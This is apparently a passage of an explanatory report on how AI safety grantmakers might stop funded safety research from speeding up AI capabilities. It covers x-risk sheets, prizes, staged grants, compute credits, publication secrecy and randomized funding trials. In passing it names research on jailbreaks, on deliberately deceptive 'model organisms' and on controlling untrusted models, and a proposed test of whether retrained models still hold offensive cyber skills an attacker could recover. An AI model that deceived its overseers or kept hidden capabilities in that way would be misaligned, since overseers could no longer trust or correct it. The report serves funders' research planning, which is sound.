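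The call also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. This probably ruled out much jailbreak research, even though jailbreak resistance is one of the safety properties that capability growth did least to improve in 2024. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards, and its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now lists the programme as archived. No one has published a comparison of its grantees' contributions to safety and to capabilities.

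A funder can also steer applicants towards certain topics. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million in 2025 for work in 21 areas. It marked its favourites and warned that it would set a high bar for three others, including new model architectures that are easier to understand. The call doesn't give leakage as a reason, but a high bar for new architectures discourages projects that could lead directly to a better model. However, one of the favourites was practical uses of interpretability, including steering models and drawing out their capabilities. A list of topics isn't a reliable filter, because leakage varies too much within a topic.

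### X-risk sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested that researchers attach an "x-risk sheet" to their papers, with 15 questions about how the work affects existential risk. Six are about the balance between safety and capabilities. One is how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. For another, researchers argue against themselves by describing a way the work could speed up capabilities or bring dangers closer.

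*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022), a study of RLHF, includes a filled-in sheet. Developers usually treat the people who judge a model's answers as interchangeable, but some judges know more than others about a given question. The researchers simulated four judges with different areas of expertise and used their feedback to train a simulated walking robot. The robot's average score was 890 when the most expert judge answered each question, versus 259 when the software picked judges at random. In a second task, balancing a pole, the average rose from 396 to 756, but the results varied so much across five runs that the gain is uncertain.

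In their sheet, they argued that better feedback could help AI systems learn goals that are hard to specify and eventually help automate alignment research. They also conceded that reward models had already made language models more capable, and that further improvements might hasten dangerous AI. Less obviously, RLHF might reduce the expertise needed to train a system, so more people could build one for harmful purposes. They expected the benefits to outweigh the risks but were unsure, and thought the answer depended mainly on whether research on reward models is good in general.

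These answers are candid, but a funder who read them would still have to settle the debate about RLHF to decide on the grant. The sheet is more useful for noticing a risk than for estimating its size.

A second example shows that a sheet can cover routes of leakage that a benchmark would miss. *Representation Engineering* (2023), co-written by Hendrycks, presents ways to steer a model's activations towards concepts such as honesty. According to its sheet, the method doesn't broadly improve general capabilities, because the underlying model stays fixed. The sheet also lists the risk that people may worry less about deceptive AI and race harder as a result. No test of the model itself would reveal this effect, which is known as risk compensation. The prediction about capabilities has held up fairly well so far. When GPT-6 Astra used a similar steering method on a small Qwen model in 2026, the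 gain in maths was no larger than a user could get by changing a setting.

A sheet takes a few hours to complete, but authors have a reason to reassure the reader, and nobody checks their answers later. A funder could make the answers checkable by asking for probabilities, such as the chance that a developer will use the method in a commercial model within three years. Suppose 40 applicants each put this at 5%. If developers use about two of the 40 methods, the forecasts were reasonable. If they use ten, the funder should discount such forecasts in the next round.

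### Measuring effects on capabilities

Funders could also require capabilities correlations for new safety benchmarks, as Ren and colleagues recommend. This takes fairly little work, since the benchmark's creators only have to run it on a few dozen models and compare the results with public scores. It would help funders avoid paying for benchmarks that mostly measure general ability. But a correlation can't show whether a method leaks, so a grant for a new training method needs to require testing models with and without it.

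Detecting a small effect requires a large test. Suppose a model answers 60% of ordinary questions correctly, and the funder wants to know whether a safety method raises this by one percentage point. If the versions with and without the method answer different questions, each must answer about 18,000 before a one-point gap can be distinguished from chance. If they answer the same questions and their results differ on only a tenth of them, about 3,800 questions are enough. The team would also have to repeat the training several times, because two runs of the same method rarely produce identical models.

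Companies that train models routinely run tests of this size, but an academic team might need extra money for them. Such tests would also have missed most of RLHF's importance, because it made products more useful while barely changing exam scores. They would have found nothing in the induction-head research, because it didn't produce a training method.

Funders also need people to read the results. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world do this kind of grantmaking and that they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year, an average of at least $17 million each. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, by staff at Coefficient Giving, says the funder closed a call for proposals partly because it didn't have enough people to run it alongside other work.

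Checking for leakage therefore takes time that the same people could spend on other work. At four hours per proposal, checking 800 applications would take one person nearly two years, while checking a shortlist of 100 would take about ten weeks. A funder has time to check carefully late in the process, but probably not at the start.

### Work that companies have little reason to fund

Funding a project that companies wouldn't pay for is less likely to replace their own spending, and the project may also be less useful to their products. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for research areas that companies wouldn't pay for. They collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted each into its best-fitting category.

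| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability of models' internal mechanisms | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 |

Human feedback and interpretability made up nearly two thirds of the papers. Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also considered the companies' incentives. A company may do safety research to protect its reputation, comply with regulations, or make its products more useful. RLHF makes products more useful, and it also protects the company's reputation by making chatbots less offensive.

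"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" identifies three areas with few or no papers where companies seem unlikely to gain much more reason to work. The first is model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study it. The second is the risks that arise when AI systems interact. The third is designs that are safe from the start, for example because a mathematical proof rules out certain behaviour.

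The 2024 list is dated, because Anthropic has since published several studies of model organisms, and AI companies now run large teams of agents, so they have more reason to care how those agents interact. A funder who relied on the list would need to update it regularly. Delaney and colleagues also warn that it can't identify good grants on its own, because they didn't consider how promising each area was or whether the research might do harm.

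Neglected research can also leak more than it seems to, because nobody else would have found the same idea soon. Suppose a project on human feedback has a 50% chance of producing an idea useful for capabilities, but a company would have found it two months later anyway. The expected head start is one month. Now suppose a project in a neglected area has only a 5% chance of producing an equally valuable idea, but nobody else would have found it for three years. Its expected head start is 1.8 months, so it leaks more on average.

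RLHF is an example of this problem. Few researchers thought it practical at first, so a funder who preferred neglected work would have had good reason to support it.

### Prizes and payment for results

With a prize, the funder doesn't have to predict leakage, because it can look at the finished work before paying. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, launched SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks. The rules in the center's *$250K in Prizes* require entries to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities", to encourage safety progress without encouraging general advances. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, provided the money for three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that eight entries shared the full $250,000.

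SafeBench shows that a funder can apply a rule about capabilities and still find winners, but not that the winning benchmarks leaked less than others would have. The competition also required entrants to publish their code and data by default, with case-by-case decisions for dangerous capabilities. Publishing them lets other researchers check a benchmark, but it also lets developers train on it.

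To limit leakage from work on training methods, a funder could pay only for safety gains beyond what a model's capabilities would predict. In the earlier example, model B gains ten points of safety over model A, and model C gains ten points of both safety and capabilities. Ordinary models as capable as C score five points higher than A for safety, so only five of C's ten safety points would count. At $10,000 per point, B's team would earn $100,000 and C's would earn $50,000. A funder who thinks faster progress in capabilities is harmful could also deduct $5,000 for each point of capabilities gained, which would leave C's team with nothing.

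Any such formula gives researchers a reason to hide capability gains. For example, a team could stop training its test model early to keep it weak, even though the method would make a fully trained model stronger. The funder would therefore have to run its own tests. Prizes also favour quick projects and teams that can afford to work before they are paid.

### Staged and conditional grants

A grant paid in stages lets the funder stop if early results look worrying. The largest recent example is Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs.

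These conditions protect the funder from paying for growth that doesn't happen, but they don't limit leakage, at least in the terms Resolution has made public. Resolution's plans do limit some of it. Resolution says it will do no large training runs, so it won't build a frontier model. Much of its work will be theory, which has leaked little in the past. But it also wants to automate much of its research, and the greater risk is that a capabilities team could use the same software.

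People could also carry ideas into or out of AI companies. Coefficient Giving describes the grant as its largest ever for AI safety and names Geoffrey Irving, who led early RLHF work at OpenAI, as Resolution's leader. Resolution pays well above what non-profits and universities usually do, which may draw researchers out of AI companies, but it says it can't match the shares those companies offer. Some of its staff may therefore leave for a company and take their skills with them. A grant can hardly prevent this, and a condition restricting such moves would make hiring harder.

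To limit leakage, a funder could pay for a project's first year, then pay for the second only if the project passes a test for effects on capabilities. Suppose it funds 100 projects this way and ten leak heavily. If the test catches seven of those but also wrongly flags a tenth of the other 90, the funder stops seven leaky projects and nine good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a heavy leak is than the loss of a good project's second year. The test must also come before publication, because ending a grant doesn't stop others from using a method that is already online.

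Funders can also set conditions on how an organisation is run. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which aims to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do in a particular setting, such as an electricity grid. ARIA planned to spend £18 million on a single organisation that would develop the machine-learning part, and asked applicants how they would govern and secure the organisation. Asking this makes sense when the work trains new systems and could be valuable to others. But good security mostly stops outsiders from taking the results, and the organisation itself can still use them to advance capabilities.

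### Computing credits

Funders can give computing credits instead of cash. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for training existing models further. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) limits the grants to safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

A team can't use these credits to hire engineers or buy its own chips. Each grant is also tiny compared with the computing cost of a single frontier model, which Delaney and colleagues put at tens of millions of dollars. If a training run cost $10 million, one grant would pay for half a percent of it. But a team can discover a useful method without a frontier model, as Chen and colleagues' agents did by testing their alignment ideas on small open models. Credits therefore limit what a team can build much more than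 what it can learn. A team that already had a computing budget can also spend the money it saves on something else.

One of the suggested projects would measure its own leakage. Thinking Machines asks whether further training can improve a model's defensive skills in cybersecurity, such as finding and fixing flaws, while improving its offensive skills as little as possible. Researchers would measure both and report the gap. They would also have to find out whether the model lacks the offensive skills or still has them in a form that an attacker could recover by retraining it.

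The supplier also benefits, because more researchers learn to use its service and their findings may improve its models. A funder who wants to support safety research without advancing any particular company could buy credits from several suppliers or pay for a shared public computing centre.

### Funding outside the leading companies

A grant to a university doesn't free up an AI company's own money for capabilities research. NSF accepted proposals only from universities and non-profit research organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a larger programme of this kind, the Alignment Project, which started in July 2025. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project had £27 million from governments, charities and AI companies. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains the company's $7.5 million contribution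 partly as a way to support ideas that researchers can pursue outside frontier laboratories.

Funding researchers outside AI companies limits the transfer of money and tools within a company. Outsiders have less access to the newest models, but fewer than 3% of the safety papers in the study of 521 contributions needed a frontier model. Academics also publish most of what they find, so funding them may slow one company's private gains but speed up the whole field.

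UK AISI received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. It judged the first applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, team capability and whether others could act on the results. It didn't list effects on capabilities as a criterion, and some of the funded projects could have such effects. For example, a team at Stanford is studying an optimiser, the part of the training software that adjusts a model's weights. The team's method should make training results more predictable, which could help people steer models towards safe behaviour. The team will also test whether a change to the model's attention blocks can make training faster and improve performance.

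If that test succeeds, any developer could use the result. A funder worried about leakage could ask the team to study predictability first and decide later whether to publish anything that speeds up training. A funder who wants developers to adopt the method might do the opposite, because a safer optimiser is much more attractive to them if it also saves money.

### Who should see the results

Funders and research teams can also limit leakage at the end of a project by controlling who sees the results. They can publish everything, publish the findings without the code, wait a few months, or share the work only with people they trust. The debate over these choices has mostly been about interpretability.

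*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a 2023 forum post, proposes "differential publishing". Researchers would publish work widely if it is unlikely to help capabilities, and at first show riskier work only to a few trusted people and organisations. The post acknowledges that interpretability had produced very few capability gains by then, but suggests this may only be because it was too far behind to be useful. Better tools would probably help both safety and capabilities, so past experience could be a poor guide. The post also predicts that a few publications will account for most of the effect, which means that publishing minor results without harm reveals little about the risk of publishing a major one.

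The post collects other researchers' views, which differ widely. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants a large interpretability community whose members share results only with one another and promise not to use them for capabilities. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, thinks the choice of research matters more than the choice of what to publish. In his view, if publishing a result would do harm, the team should probably have worked on something else. He also thinks beginners worry about this far too much. Stephen Casper points out that many methods for making models easier to understand also make them perform worse, and that publishing those methods may be especially important.

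Nanda's argument supports screening projects over secrecy, but only if researchers can see the danger before they start. Olsson and colleagues set out to explain in-context learning, and they would have struggled to predict that others would use their work to improve a competing architecture nine months later.

Privately shared results are also more likely to leak as the group grows. If each member has a 1% chance per year of passing a result on, a group of five has about a 5% chance of a leak in the first year, and a group of 50 has about a 40% chance. Commenters on the post suggested a website where authors choose who can read each paper and readers agree not to use it for capabilities work without permission. Breaches would be hard to prove, because ideas are easy to rediscover or disguise.

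AI companies already decide which research is safe to publish. In 2023, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah wrote that the company treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and formally reviews difficult cases. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what counts as safe, so outsiders can't tell how often the review stops a paper or whether it stops the right ones. Withholding a result also doesn't stop Anthropic from using it in its own models. A funder who wants secrecy to limit leakage, and not just give one company a lead, would have to restrict internal use as well.

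Public funders have less freedom to withhold results, because taxpayers usually expect to see what they paid for. These funders could defend a delay of a few months more easily than permanent secrecy.

### What secrecy costs

The main argument against secrecy is that it slows the small safety field more than the large capabilities field. Suppose ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and both groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, that field would grow by only 10%, and what they contribute to it by accident while working on safety should be smaller. But if safety researchers stopped sharing results with one another, their progress might slow by half.

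The earlier break-even example can show how much this matters. There, safety grows from 10 to 14 in the four years before AI becomes dangerous. If secrecy slows safety research by a share x and capabilities research by a share y, safety at the danger point is:

10 + 4 × (1 − x) / (1 − y)

Secrecy therefore helps only if it slows capabilities research by a larger percentage than safety research. If it slows safety research by 50% and capabilities research by 10%, safety reaches only 12.2.

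A loss of half is probably too pessimistic, since researchers could still share results within trusted groups. The table is based on an assumed 10% slowdown if all safety research is kept private. It also includes a policy of keeping only the riskiest tenth of papers private, which slows safety research by 1% and prevents nine tenths of the leakage.

| Share of capability progress that depends on published safety research | Safety if all research is public | Safety if all research is private | Safety if only the riskiest tenth is private |
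|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.0 | 13.6 | 14.0 |
| 3% | 14.0 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| 10% | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.4 |

Christiano estimated safety researchers' contribution at below 1%, and at that level secrecy either has no effect on safety or reduces it. Some people in the publication debate think publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities research by about 10%. If so, complete secrecy still gains nothing, but the selective policy gains 0.4 points, about as much as five months of safety research.

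The selective policy depends on reviewers who can recognise the riskiest papers. If they did no better than chance, they would prevent only a tenth of the leakage, and the gain would disappear even in the bottom row. A funder could test reviewers' judgement by asking them to rank new papers by risk and checking the rankings a few years later. A quicker but weaker test would be to have them rank papers from 2022, without looking up what happened next, and check whether they put the induction-head paper near the top. It would be hard to find good reviewers who didn't already know the answer.

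The calculation also assumes the funder wants as much safety as possible before a danger point. Someone who thinks faster AI progress is good would count the lost capability gains as another drawback of secrecy.

### Comparing the designs

The last column applies each design to the two known cases of reuse. These are judgements with the benefit of hindsight.

| Design | Leakage it could limit | Main cost | Effect on RLHF and induction heads |
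|---|---|---|---|
| Scope rule against safety through general performance | Capabilities research labelled as safety | Very little | Probably none |
| X-risk sheet | Any route the authors can foresee | A few hours per project, and time to review it | Might have flagged RLHF |
| Tests of effects on capabilities | Methods that directly improve a model | Computing power and repeated training | Probably none |
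| Preference for neglected work | Company spending that the grant would replace | Regular surveys of what companies do | Might have favoured both |
| Prizes with a capabilities rule | Methods that gain safety only through capabilities | Independent testing, and less support for slow projects | Probably none |
| Staged grants | Later work on a method that proves risky | Some good projects lose funding | Little, unless the check came before publication |
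| Restricted computing credits | Use of grants to train large models | Less freedom for researchers | Probably none |
| Funding outside leading companies | Transfers of money and tools within a company | Less access to the newest models | Might have slowed OpenAI's use of RLHF |
| Delayed or private publication | Reuse by other developers | Slower safety research | Would have delayed reuse of both |

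The least burdensome designs mostly filter out projects that add little to safety. Only delayed or private publication would clearly have changed how RLHF and induction heads reached developers, but it is also the design most likely to slow good safety research. A funder worried about leakage could reasonably compromise by applying the less burdensome filters to every proposal and reserving staged payments and delayed publication for the few that could change how developers build or train models.

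### A feasible trial

Funders could learn much more about the effects of their grants by choosing some at random. Reviewers are usually good at spotting the best and worst proposals but disagree about the ones in between. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery to choose among acceptable proposals for some grants since 2013, and the British Academy began a similar trial in 2022. An AI safety funder could do the same with proposals its reviewers rate about equally, then compare what happens to the winning and losing projects.

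For five years, the funder would track uses of the ideas in each proposal, counting those in safety research and in capabilities research separately. Some uses would appear in citations, and others in shared code, in developers' technical reports on their models, or in the researchers' later jobs. The people judging whether a use counts shouldn't know which proposals won. AI models could do much of the first reading, as one did for the 521 safety papers.

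The largest gap in the data is what companies do in private. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all support the Alignment Project, which could help to fill this gap by asking them each year, in confidence, which applicants' ideas they had used in their models. The companies might forget or refuse to answer, but as long as they didn't know who had won the lottery, the missing answers shouldn't favour either winners or losers.

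Some losing projects would find money elsewhere and go ahead anyway. The trial would still be useful, because it would measure the net effect of the grant. If losing projects produced as much capability progress as winning ones, the grants caused no net leakage, even if developers used the grantees' ideas heavily.

The trial would need more proposals than a single funding round can provide. Suppose developers use the ideas from 5% of losing proposals and 15% of winning ones. The trial would then need about 140 proposals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 40 of the Alignment Project's 101 full proposals were close enough to call equal, the trial would need seven such rounds, so several funders would have to pool their results. Tracking all the proposals for five years, at five hours per proposal per year, would take about four years of one person's work.

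A funder could learn about specific designs sooner by giving grants to everyone in the trial and randomising only the terms. For example, half the teams might wait six months before publishing but share their results with other safety researchers in the meantime. If developers' use of the results fell by more than safety researchers' use did, the delay would have improved the balance between safety and capabilities. This would be easier to accept than a lottery for the money, though some academics would object to the wait, especially those looking for jobs.

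Even without a lottery, a funder could compare past proposals just above and just below the cutoff, much as Azoulay and colleagues did with medical grants. NSF and UK AISI already have the applications and scores, so they could start now. The evidence would be weaker than a lottery's because the two groups might differ in quality.

Researchers would learn little about rare breakthroughs from any of these studies. If one funded project in 100 led to something as influential as RLHF, a trial with 140 winning proposals would have about a three-in-four chance of including at least one. But researchers couldn't tell from a single case whether the grant had caused the breakthrough. They would have to reconstruct its history, as they have tried to do for RLHF.
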